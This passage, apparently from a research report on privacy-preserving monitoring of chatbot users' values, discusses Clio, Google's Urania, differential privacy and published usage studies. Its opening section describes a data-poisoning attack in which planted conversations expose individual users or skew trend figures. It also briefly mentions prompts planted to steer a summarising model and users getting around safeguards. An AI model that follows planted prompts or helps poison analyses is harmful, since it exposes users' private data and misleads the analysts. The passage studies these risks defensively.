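Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic considers these two attackers separately, although the danger comes from combining them. A researcher who helped design a study knows its questions, and could plant conversations or share the questions with someone who would. Publishing the clusters also gives outsiders something to gain. The main remaining obstacle is the number of conversations an attacker would need, and Annamalai and colleagues point out that Anthropic itself has reported malicious actors sending Claude huge numbers of conversations.

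Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It describes "industrial-scale" efforts to copy Claude's abilities, often through networks of fraudulent accounts, and reports that new defences have cut the data these campaigns harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. But that figure measures how much data attackers extracted, and someone planting conversations only needs to get them into the analysis.

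Annamalai and colleagues think that no amount of testing is enough without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, since an attacker can adapt to any filter. Their attack was much less precise against Urania, a similar system with such a guarantee, though they concede that Urania loses much useful detail. Ted agrees that improvised protections are easy to overrate, but suggests that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because of the sampling and partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. The second reason no longer holds, as Anthropic released the aggregate data from all three outside studies in August 2026 and hopes to expand the programme.

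Anthropic probably has the stronger practical argument when studies are occasional and their dates unannounced. Its argument would be weaker for influence monitoring, which has to repeat the same questions on a regular schedule, so an attacker would know what to plant and when. If the monitoring covered every user's conversations each month, as in the invented example, sampling would offer no protection either.

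Planted conversations could also distort the trend without exposing anyone. Anthropic treats this as a problem of research integrity, not privacy, but anyone monitoring values would have to take it seriously. In the example of a million users, 5,000 fake accounts that all put achievement first would produce roughly the whole half-point rise.

A monitor mostly needs counts of fixed answers, which can't include stray details from a user's chat. Annamalai and colleagues accept that fixed categories give an attacker less to exploit, though planted accounts could still push a very small group above the minimum size. A provider could further reduce the risk by publishing results only as shares of the whole user base and by keeping the dates of any open-ended runs secret until they end.

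## Differential privacy for conversation summaries

Filters like those in Clio, Anthropic's tool, stop the leaks their designers anticipated, whereas differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a provider publishes, whatever an attacker already knows. Google has built two systems that offer this guarantee. Urania describes clusters of conversations, as Clio does, and "provably private insights" counts a model's answers to predefined questions.

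### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, here called *M*, that takes a set of records and uses some randomness to produce a result for publication. Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible results,

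$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The probability of any result when Joanne's conversation is included is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times its probability without the conversation, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies when the two datasets are swapped. The factor *e*<sup>ε</sup> is 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, 148 for ε = 5, and about 22,000 for ε = 10.

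Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Joanne's conversation is in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, no published result can raise that chance above 73%. If ε is 5, a result could raise it as high as 99.3%. These limits hold even if the observer planted all the other conversations.

The allowance δ is necessary when a procedure publishes words or labels from the data. If only Joanne used a word, it cannot appear in the output without her data, and *e*<sup>ε</sup> times zero is still zero. The allowance caps the chance that the word appears when her data is included, and providers set δ very low.

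The guarantee doesn't stop people from inferring things about Joanne from facts about a group. If a release shows that most nurses who ask about new jobs put pay first, a reader may guess that Joanne does too. But the reader could have made much the same guess even if Joanne had never used the chatbot.

### Noise on a count

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number that is probably small. Liu and colleagues use a version with whole numbers, where the noise *Z* takes the value *z* with probability

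$$\Pr[Z=z]=\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\;e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$$

With ε = 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time and between −4 and 4 about 99% of the time.

In the invented example of a million users, 200,000 get a yes. Suppose Joanne is one of them and the provider publishes 200,003. With her in the data, the noise must have been 3, which has a probability of 2.3%. Without her, the true count would be 199,999 and the noise would have to be 4, which has a probability of 0.85%. The first probability is *e* times the second, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. No other published number gives a larger ratio, because the probability of the noise falls by a factor of *e* with each step away from zero.

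The size of the noise depends on how much one record can change the count, not on the number of records. Noise of 4 is trivial in a count of 200,000 but could turn a count of 6 into 2 or 10. The rise of 5,000 in the example would still be detectable with much stronger protection, since even with ε = 0.04 the noise would be within about 115 of zero 99% of the time.

### Combining results

If a provider publishes several results from the same records, their privacy budgets (ε) add up, which is called **composition**. Ten questions about values with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 1. In one deployment that Ted describes, each metric has ε = 0.44 per day and each user contributes to at most six metrics, for a daily total of 2.64. Repeating a measurement every month also adds to the total.

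When results cover separate groups of records, their privacy budgets aren't added together. Each conversation gets only one of the answers "yes", "no" and "not shown", so a provider can add noise with ε = 1 to each of the three counts and the total budget is still 1.

The other important property is **post-processing**, which means that no calculation on the published results can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This solves the subtraction problem in Anthropic's threat model, where a reader could work out a withheld count from the others. With noisy counts, subtraction gives only another noisy number. Post-processing also lets a provider give differentially private results to a language model and publish whatever it writes about them.

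### A user with 300 conversations

The provider decides what counts as a record. Suppose the data include 300 conversations Joanne had in a year. With record-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by one conversation, so removing everything she wrote takes 300 steps, and each step can multiply the probability of a result by up to *e*<sup>ε</sup>. If ε = 1 per conversation, the guarantee for Joanne has ε = 300, which gives her no meaningful protection. An observer might learn little about any one conversation but still find out that someone keeps discussing the same illness.

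With user-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by everything one user contributed. Joanne's 300 conversations could then change a count by 300, so the noise would have to be 300 times as large as it would be for a single conversation. Limiting what each user contributes reduces the noise needed. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) scales down any user's contribution that exceeds a fixed maximum. If the maximum is 10 and Joanne has 240 conversations that put achievement first and 60 that put benevolence first, she adds 8 to the count for achievement and 2 to the count for benevolence. A user with four conversations is below the maximum, so all four count in full.

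*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a limit on each user's contribution distorts the totals if it is too low and requires more noise than necessary if it is too high. When analysts don't choose a limit, Google's system estimates one near the 83rd percentile of contributions, so roughly the top sixth of contributors have their contributions reduced. In a values monitor, these would be the heavy users, whom a chatbot has the most opportunities to influence. But a monitor that is supposed to count people should not count one person 300 times.

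### How Urania works

Urania adds noise wherever information from the conversations could reach the output.

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centres, with enough randomness that no single conversation can have much effect on them. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It never releases these assignments, because a list of them would show which conversations were in the data.
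3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise, and drops any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold. If an empty cluster passes by chance, it gets random keywords.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks at most five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Joanne's might be "career", "salary", "relocation" and "relationships". Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. Because one conversation can change up to five counts, the noise is five times as large as it would be for one keyword.
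5. A language model writes the cluster's name and description from the keywords alone.

The last step is post-processing. The model that writes the description has no access to Leeds, Bristol or Mark, so it can't reveal them even if it ignores its instructions or a user has planted a malicious prompt.

A keyword list drawn from users' conversations could itself reveal private information. Liu and colleagues tried one list drawn from the public WildChat collection and others drawn from the conversations under study. A word enters the latter lists only if the noisy count of conversations it appears in passes a threshold. With ε = 1, five keywords per conversation and an assumed δ of one in a million, their formula gives a threshold of 66.

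That threshold counts conversations, not people. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, write that the noise ensures that only keywords common to multiple users get through. But a single user with 300 conversations about an unusual project could push the project's name over the threshold. A model then cuts the candidates down to about 200, which might remove the name, but the differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on this step or ensure that it removes the name.

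Urania's total budget is the sum of the budgets for its three noisy steps:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon_{\text{centres}}+\varepsilon_{\text{sizes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}$$

The δ comes from the clustering. The keyword counts use their budget only once, even with thousands of clusters, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. Budgets of 10 for the cluster centres, 1 for the cluster sizes and 5 for the keywords add up to 16. In the experiments, building the keyword list privately from the same conversations adds 1, for a total of 17.

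### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared the results with those of a simplified Clio without formal privacy guarantees. The table shows how many of the topics in the non-private summaries also appeared in Urania's, and how often a model judge preferred Urania's summary of a conversation.

| Budget for centres | Budget for keywords | Total, with sizes and keyword list | Topic overlap | Private summary preferred |
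|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |
| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 0.907 | – |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the top row to 300 in the fourth. Liu and colleagues call the fourth row "high privacy", but its total of 5 still allows a factor of 148. The top row allows a factor of about 24 million, so its formal guarantee is very weak.

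Much of the loss came early, when cutting the budget for centres from 10 to 8 reduced the number of summaries by 11% and topic overlap by 36%. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which found fewer usable centres as the budget shrank and placed many of them far from any conversations. But the keyword budget fell at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

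Across all the settings, including other keyword lists, the judge chose the private summary 62–70% of the time. But when a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both kinds averaged below 1.4, so the judge was mostly choosing between bad summaries. The private summaries were also vaguer. For example, when one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private pipeline filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice the lost detail more than the model did.

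The evidence that Urania leaks less in practice is also thin. In half of 200 runs, Liu and colleagues hid one sensitive conversation among 99 ordinary ones. They then tried to tell from the summaries which runs contained it. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 200 runs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the test barely separates the two systems. Annamalai and colleagues' planted conversations were a harder test, and Urania resisted them much better than Clio did.

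### Minority topics

A small topic can disappear from Urania's output at several points. Private k-means may not place a centre near it, in which case its conversations go into a larger nearby cluster, where more common keywords may be chosen over its own. A word outside the list of 200 can't appear at all, which is how Liu and colleagues explain the missing "Russian".

Suppose a few thousand users start to write more about religious duty when they ask for family advice. With 3,700 clusters, these conversations might have their own cluster, but with 300 they would probably fall into a general cluster about families, whose description would stay the same. An analyst couldn't tell whether the topic was missing because of the noise or because nobody had raised it. Liu and colleagues also could not determine which topics their system lost. They think better clustering methods might help, though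 some loss of detail seems inherent to differential privacy.

A fixed question would keep this group much more visible. If the answer for religious duty is yes for 3,000 people in a million, noise with ε = 1 changes that count by only a few.

### Fixed questions and a test on real traffic

In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared clusters with fixed categories by testing how well an AI agent could answer analysts' questions from each system's output alone. On WildChat with ε = 1, the agent got 6% right using Urania's summaries, 35% using counts of categories that a model proposed without access to the data, and 45% using categories found privately in the data.

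Their own system, SHIP, reached 63%. It identifies which conversation attributes the questions depend on and combines categories found in the data with others that a model generates. It then releases a table of synthetic rows whose totals and combinations resemble the real ones. A values monitor could use this table to check, for example, whether a rise in achievement is concentrated in conversations about work.

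The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it for this kind of question, and because the reference answers used three levels of categories, as SHIP does. Urania is meant for exploring data without questions in mind. Raising ε to 10, which reduces the noise, only brought Urania to 7%, so noise was not its main problem here. SHIP fell to 59% with the same change, which suggests that these scores vary by several points for reasons unrelated to privacy.

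Urania's clusters are as hard to compare over time as Clio's. Razeghi's system avoids this problem by measuring concepts fixed in advance, though the experiments used complaints, product reviews and restaurant reviews, not chats.

Google has since combined Urania's clusters with fixed questions. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) applied this combination to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. A model answered 21 yes/no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. The total privacy budget for all the published statistics was at most 0.04, with δ = 0, far stricter than in the 2025 experiments.

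Random sampling helps to make such a small budget possible, since an observer can't know whether a given conversation was in the sample. If each conversation has a probability *q* of selection, a procedure with budget ε on the sample has a smaller budget ε′ for the traffic as a whole:

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\!\left(1+q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right)$$

With *q* = 1/100 and ε = 1, ε′ is about 0.017.

The privacy budget of 0.04 protects one conversation. For a user with 300 conversations in the traffic, it could add up to 12, which would allow that user's data to change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 160,000. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also can't tell whether a user returned, so this design could support a repeated cross-section but not a panel. They treat their percentages as a guide to direction and rank, partly because nobody could check the model's answers against the conversations.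 A monitor looking for a half-point change would need more precision.

Liu and colleagues left open two extensions of Urania that influence monitoring would need: user-level privacy, and an ongoing version that can take in new conversations and update its keywords and clusters while keeping its privacy guarantee.

### Provably private insights

Urania's guarantee covers only what the provider publishes. Users still have to trust the provider to add the noise and not to read the conversations. In October 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced Google's provably private insights, a system that lets outsiders check both. It relies on trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, and that can prove which program is running.

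The underlying technique, confidential federated analytics, began with Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that it found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary in two days. The guarantee was ε = ln(3) per device per week, so one device's typing in a week could make any result at most three times as likely, plus a small probability δ. An earlier method, in which phones added noise before uploading, gave a weaker guarantee of ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads.

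Provably private insights adds a language model, so that the system can analyse free text:

1. The phone encrypts a record and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the values of ε and δ. Before uploading, it checks that the policy and the software that manages the keys are in a public log.
2. The key software, which itself runs in secure hardware, gives decryption keys only to programs that match the policy. It also limits how often they can use a record, since an analyst who repeated the same count many times could average out the noise.
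3. Inside the secure hardware, a language model labels the record. The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next.
4. Another program adds up the labels, limits each contribution, adds noise and removes labels whose counts are too low. Only the resulting histogram leaves the secure hardware.

Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* illustrates this with a voice note about an insurance claim that contains names, numbers and addresses. The model labels the note "Reminder" and adds it to the count for that label. A rare label such as "Alien encounter" would not appear in the results. The analyst can change the question at any time, because noise is added to the answers regardless of the question. Even a question written to single out one person would produce only a noisy count.

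Cheu and colleagues leave the question the model is asked out of the policy, since the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on it. The drawback of this flexibility is that a user's phone can confirm that Google will add noise, but not whether the model will label the topic of a recording or the speaker's religious values.

### Use in the Recorder app

Google uses the system in Recorder, an app for Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. The system takes a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Gemma 3 4B, a small open model running on AMD processors with secure hardware, sorts the transcripts into topics. Lagzdin and Ramage report a user-level guarantee of ε = 1 for their published example.

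Cheu and colleagues describe the protected unit more narrowly, as a single upload from a device. Anyone who wants a weekly guarantee for each user therefore has to schedule uploads accordingly. Protecting each upload protects a user's whole week if their phone uploads once that week, but the guarantee for the user is far weaker if it uploads 300 times. Google plans to group uploads by user and period inside the secure hardware, using an encrypted identifier that the phone can change from time to time.

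Scale is another limit. According to Tandon, Google's production workloads run on ordinary processors and handle up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, and models with more than 20 billion parameters remain a challenge. Gemma 3 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, may be large enough to recognise a business meeting, but judging whether someone puts achievement ahead of family is harder.

A chatbot provider would also gain less from this system than Google does with Recorder. Recorder's transcripts start on the phone, and encryption keeps Google from reading them. A chatbot usually runs on the provider's servers, which may already log the conversations. Secure hardware could let outsiders verify that the monitoring program never exposed individual chats, but not that nobody had read the logs.

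### Adding cryptography in 2026

Secure hardware may still let an attacker infer something from how long a program runs, how it uses memory or how large the encrypted files are. Gascón and Raykova (2026) note in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find new attacks of this kind. In May 2026, the two announced a further layer of protection that doesn't depend on the hardware.

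Each phone encrypts its numbers in a way that lets the server add them up without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, and the decrypted total includes noise. Even if the hardware fails, the server's memory never contains anyone's unencrypted numbers. Each contributing phone needs to send only one message, whereas earlier methods required phones to stay online for several rounds.

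Google plans to use the system first in Android's SafetyCore service, to measure how well on-device safety tools work. The server can only add up encrypted numbers, so values monitoring would require a model on the phone to read and label the conversations first. Cheu and colleagues point out that models small enough to run on phones limit the quality of the labels and can slow the device down.

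## What published usage studies measure

A provider's results depend on the questions it asks of the data, whichever privacy method it uses. AI companies have published several large studies of how people use their products, mostly to understand work, product design or the economy. These studies cover tasks and topics in detail but rarely address values.

### What the companies count

The study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Harvard Business School's AI Institute, the team worked with messages stripped of identifying details. Language models sorted the messages into categories, and no researcher saw what users had written. The sample covers only the consumer plans, not the versions OpenAI sells to businesses and universities.

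Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on the use of Claude, the latest from June 2026. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February, when it also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Any change since the previous sample in November might therefore have come from the new model, the time of year or a different set of users. Anthropic introduced continuous sampling in June, which at least lets an analyst check whether a change began on the day of a release.

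Google started a similar series in July 2026. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and the Gemini API, which lets other software use the model.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from different companies. The team came from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They used metadata, such as the time of each request, the model and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and had no access to the text of the conversations. To identify topics, they used the output of software that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who agree to this in return for a discount.

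| Service | Sample | Unit | Privacy method | What the study tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 1.1 million conversations over 13 months | Message | Models classify de-identified messages, and researchers see no text | Topics, and the split between work and other use |
| Claude (June 2026) | A slice of each day's conversations | Conversation | Models classify conversations, and analysts see totals | Requests by day and hour, type of output, purpose, and how much users leave to Claude |
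| Gemini and AI Mode | 15 million interactions | Interaction | De-identified data and privacy-preserving algorithms | Economic activities and tasks (first edition) |
| OpenRouter | Metadata on billions of requests | Token | Researchers see no text, and users opt in to topic labels | Weekly use of each model, and topics since May 2025 |

Microsoft's report on its Copilot chatbot describes the daily rhythms of use. IBM's article about the report quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, whose questions were about product development: which features would support people in those rhythms and which topics Microsoft should prioritize.

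A study's results can depend on whether it counts messages, conversations or tokens. Five of Joanne's six messages were about pay and promotion, and one mentioned her partner Mark. A study that picks one of her messages at random has a five-in-six chance of getting one about pay and promotion. OpenAI partly makes up for this by also giving its classifiers some of the earlier messages in the conversation. A study that counts conversations would count hers once and include both sides of the dilemma. A study that counts tokens would give her more weight if she pasted in her employment contract. OpenRouter's topic software reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it would miss a mention of Mark at the end of a long one.

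None of the units in the table is a person, which is what influence monitoring would need to count.

### Why a change in topics is not a change in values

Chatterji and colleagues report that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million a day to 716 million, while other messages grew eightfold. Total traffic grew almost sixfold, so many of the people writing in 2025 had probably not used ChatGPT a year earlier. The rise in the non-work share therefore does not show that users came to care less about their jobs.

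Topics also change with the day of the week. In its June report, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, presumably without any change in users' values. If traffic were the same every day, one extra weekend day in a 30-day month would raise the month's share of personal conversations by about half a percentage point. That is as large as the whole rise in the invented example of a million users.

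Some of the published categories probably contain many conversations that express values. Anthropic's classifier labels each conversation by the main thing Claude produces, and 11% are labeled "guidance". More than 80% of these are personal, and Joanne's would probably be one of them. But the label records only that Claude gave advice, so users who put their partner first are counted together with users who put the salary first.

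The June report comes closest to measuring values in a survey. Anthropic asked people to describe in their own words what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, and a language model tagged the answers by theme. Over half the respondents hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, careers that still mattered or new kinds of jobs. Just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their work, and about a third hoped for widely shared economic gains.

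Anthropic also linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 sessions from each of them. Those who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, their job security and the meaning they found in work. The result barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm. But a single survey can't show whether delegating made people more optimistic or optimistic people delegated more.

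The survey would be much more useful for monitoring influence if it were repeated with the same people and included a standard questionnaire about values. Analysts could then check whether changes in what people write match changes in what they report about themselves. The sample would also need to be broader. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the survey provides little information about occasional users.

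### How few conversations are about voting

Few conversations are about political choices, which seem a promising place to look for values because they often set one value against another. Before the US midterm elections, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for.

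If all 250,000 conversations came from the US, about 14,400 were political, 1,275 were about elections or voting, and 25 asked for help with a vote. If some came from other countries, the US counts are smaller. Half a percent of those 25 is an eighth of a conversation. Dividing the 25 by state or age would also leave groups far too small to publish safely.

Even the 5.75% overstates how much of the traffic reveals political values, because it includes people following the news, researching policy for work and trying to use government services. Someone who asks where a candidate stands on housing is evidently interested in the issue, but the question doesn't reveal whether they want more housing or less.

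The amount of political conversation also depends heavily on events. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the October share. A monitor could collect more relevant conversations by sampling around elections, but campaigns, newspapers and relatives are also trying hardest to change people's minds then, so it would be harder to trace any shift to the chatbot.

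People were much more likely to ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help them weigh their options or decide how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in contests that get more publicity. Claude's influence could be greatest in these less publicized contests, since voters may have heard little about them elsewhere. But only a few conversations would probably be about any one judicial race, and a national average would hide a change in that race.

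*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis by the newsletter freesystems (2026), likewise found that Americans get information from Claude rather than recommendations, and seek more of it near elections. But it used data from Anthropic's Economic Index, so any conversations Anthropic's classifier miscategorized would also be miscategorized in the newsletter's analysis.

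### Data from outside the companies

Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, objects that there is "no independent source to corroborate" what AI companies publish about usage. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations that researchers collected with users' consent. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the platform contains 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

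A company's report usually covers only its own models, so a collection that includes many companies' models is useful. If users of one chatbot changed and similar users of the others did not, that chatbot would be a more likely cause. But the collection is too small for this comparison. The average user contributed about five conversations, and at the rate Anthropic found for Claude, only two or three of the 24,521 conversations would include a request for help with a vote.

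Independent data can also show what company reports leave out. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, notes that recent reports by two AI companies don't mention erotic or pornographic content. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play was one of the most popular uses of OpenRouter, though their role-play category also includes adult material. An influence monitor that left out such conversations might miss some of the users most emotionally involved with a chatbot.

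*AI Fiction in the Wild* uses WildChat and calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind. WildChat's creators offered people access to chatbots and asked them twice to agree to the collection and release of their conversations. The published version replaces each user's IP address with a code and gives an estimated state or region. Some users nevertheless typed personal and sensitive information into their chats.

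WildChat's chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, so their users probably know more about technology than most people do. They also knew that strangers might read what they wrote, so someone in Joanne's position might ask for help with a cover letter without mentioning Mark. The codes are also a poor way to follow individuals, because a person's IP address can change and a whole household can share one.

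Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has much more data on each person. It covers 73,852 people in the US who volunteered to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures are based on 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults, or about one a week from each. A language model read the person's side of each conversation and assigned it one of 28 subjects. Health was the most common, at about one conversation in ten. Questions about schoolwork rose and fell with the school calendar, and conversations about politics with the news.

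Rutgers University researchers also measured topics, but their data could support a study of values. They have a year of conversations from the same people and some information about each person, so they could check whether individuals changed or only the mix of users did. Volunteers may differ from other users, which makes the averages a poor guide to the whole population, but a change within the same volunteers would still be informative. However, the average adult had about four conversations a month, and few of those involved a hard choice, so many people would probably have too little relevant text for a monthly measurement.

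### Outside researchers using Anthropic's data

Public datasets let researchers read the conversations but may not resemble a provider's traffic. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside teams study real Claude conversations without reading them. The teams, from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, designed their own studies, and Anthropic's tool ran their questions on the conversations. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* gives the Stanford sample as 249,834.

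The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for the company. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

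Accuracy is the hardest of the four grounds for an outsider to assess. Anthropic may well have been right to drop the badly worded facet from the Oxford results, but nobody outside the company could check this against the conversations. A provider could also cite inaccuracy to dismiss an unwelcome finding about its influence on users.

The Stanford team found that in over half of Claude conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted, so people mostly seem to stay in charge of the work. The study doesn't show whether Claude affects what they want from the work.

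The Oxford team came closer to that question by studying how people feel while they use Claude. In early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Warm replies may cheer people up, or cheerful people may get warmer replies. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation, so its rating of one side may have affected its rating of the other.

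METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Its preliminary results suggest that newer Claude models save more than older ones. The calculation depends on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, so METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. A values monitor would need a similar check of the judge model's answers against another measurement, such as a questionnaire. This would be harder, because how much someone cares about achievement can't be measured as directly as the time a task takes.

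Anthropic found the pilot costly to run and slow by AI lab standards. Its own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks as they see results. The outside teams could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review before they could see it, so they had to test their questions on WildChat instead. Anthropic is still working out how many studies it can support at once and how outsiders could develop better questions in advance.

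Influence monitoring would avoid some of these delays by keeping the same questions for years, so the teams would perfect the wording only once. Monthly monitoring would still need twelve privacy reviews a year, but checking a short table of counts should take far less time than reading hundreds of new cluster descriptions.

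## How values are read from conversations, and how reliably

Usage studies mostly count topics, which a judge model can recognise fairly well. To count values, a provider needs a value facet, which is a question about what a user's words indicate is important to them. Researchers have built several such facets since 2025. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and there is much less evidence that they are accurate than there is for topics.

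### Building a value facet

A value facet starts with a list of values, which can come from psychology. Rahman and colleagues explain that Schwartz's refined theory divides his ten broad values into nineteen narrower ones. Benevolence, for example, splits into caring for the people close to you and being someone they can rely on. A standard questionnaire with 57 items, three per value, measures the same nineteen values, so researchers can compare what people write with what they report about themselves.

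The list can also come from the conversations. The judge model names the values it finds, and researchers then group the names. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) reduced 3,307 such names to 339 groups. Such a list includes values that psychologists' lists leave out, such as clarity and thoroughness, but it has no matching questionnaire to check it against.

The next step is to write the question and the possible answers. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a fairly complete design, though for chats between people on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The judge model reads a whole exchange but rates only one person in it. For each of Schwartz's ten values, it writes a sentence of analysis and gives a rating from 1 (the person shows the opposite of the value) to 5 (the person shows it strongly). It can also answer "No data". In pilot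 tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values nobody had discussed.

The judge model also scores how much each conversation reveals about values, from 0 to 100, and how clearly each value appears. Clearer evidence counts for more in the person's overall profile, so a chat about when to meet for lunch barely affects it.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses one model to mark which values are present in a text and a second to score the text's stance on each of them as −1, 0 or +1. This distinguishes cases where the user opposes tradition from cases where tradition never came up.

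Finally, people label a sample of the same texts, ideally without seeing the model's labels, and the researchers compare the two sets. A provider that does not let its staff read users' conversations has to use public collections or chats that users have submitted as feedback, which may not resemble its ordinary traffic.

### One message, several labels

Suppose a user called Omar writes: "Help me text my mum that I can't visit this weekend. I have to finish a project by Monday. Make it warm, I don't want to hurt her." The table shows labels that a careful reader could justify giving this message under different versions of the question.

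| Question and possible answers | Defensible label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user put personal achievement ahead of obligations to others? Yes or no | Yes | Omar chooses the project over the visit |
| The same question, with "not shown" added | Not shown | One busy weekend may say little about his priorities |
| Which one of Schwartz's ten values is clearest? | Achievement or benevolence | He is working, but he also asks for a warm message |
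| Which one of the nineteen is clearest? | Interpersonal conformity | This value means avoiding upsetting others |
| Which values does the user state explicitly, if any? | None, or "kindness" | He mentions a deadline and the tone he wants |

The first question, from the invented example of a million users, doesn't specify whether colleagues count. If Omar's colleagues can't start until he finishes, the project is also an obligation to others, and the answer could be no. The judge model's instructions would have to cover this and many similar cases, and revising the instructions later could change the monthly figure.

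### Values in 700,000 conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published attempt to label users' values. It used Clio on 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. A judge model first removed conversations that mainly called for facts, such as requests to check a line of code, which left 308,210 (44%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that Claude and the user expressed, in one to four words each, or answered "none".

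The researchers were mainly interested in Claude, and they used different rules for identifying its values and users' values. They counted values that Claude stated or that its choices implied. If Claude suggested that someone unhappy at work reshape their own role, that counted as "personal agency". To respect users' privacy, they counted only values that users stated explicitly. A user who says a reunion should strengthen family bonds expresses "family bonds". If the same user compares a resort with a cheaper campground, the model should not infer a concern about relatives who can't afford the resort.

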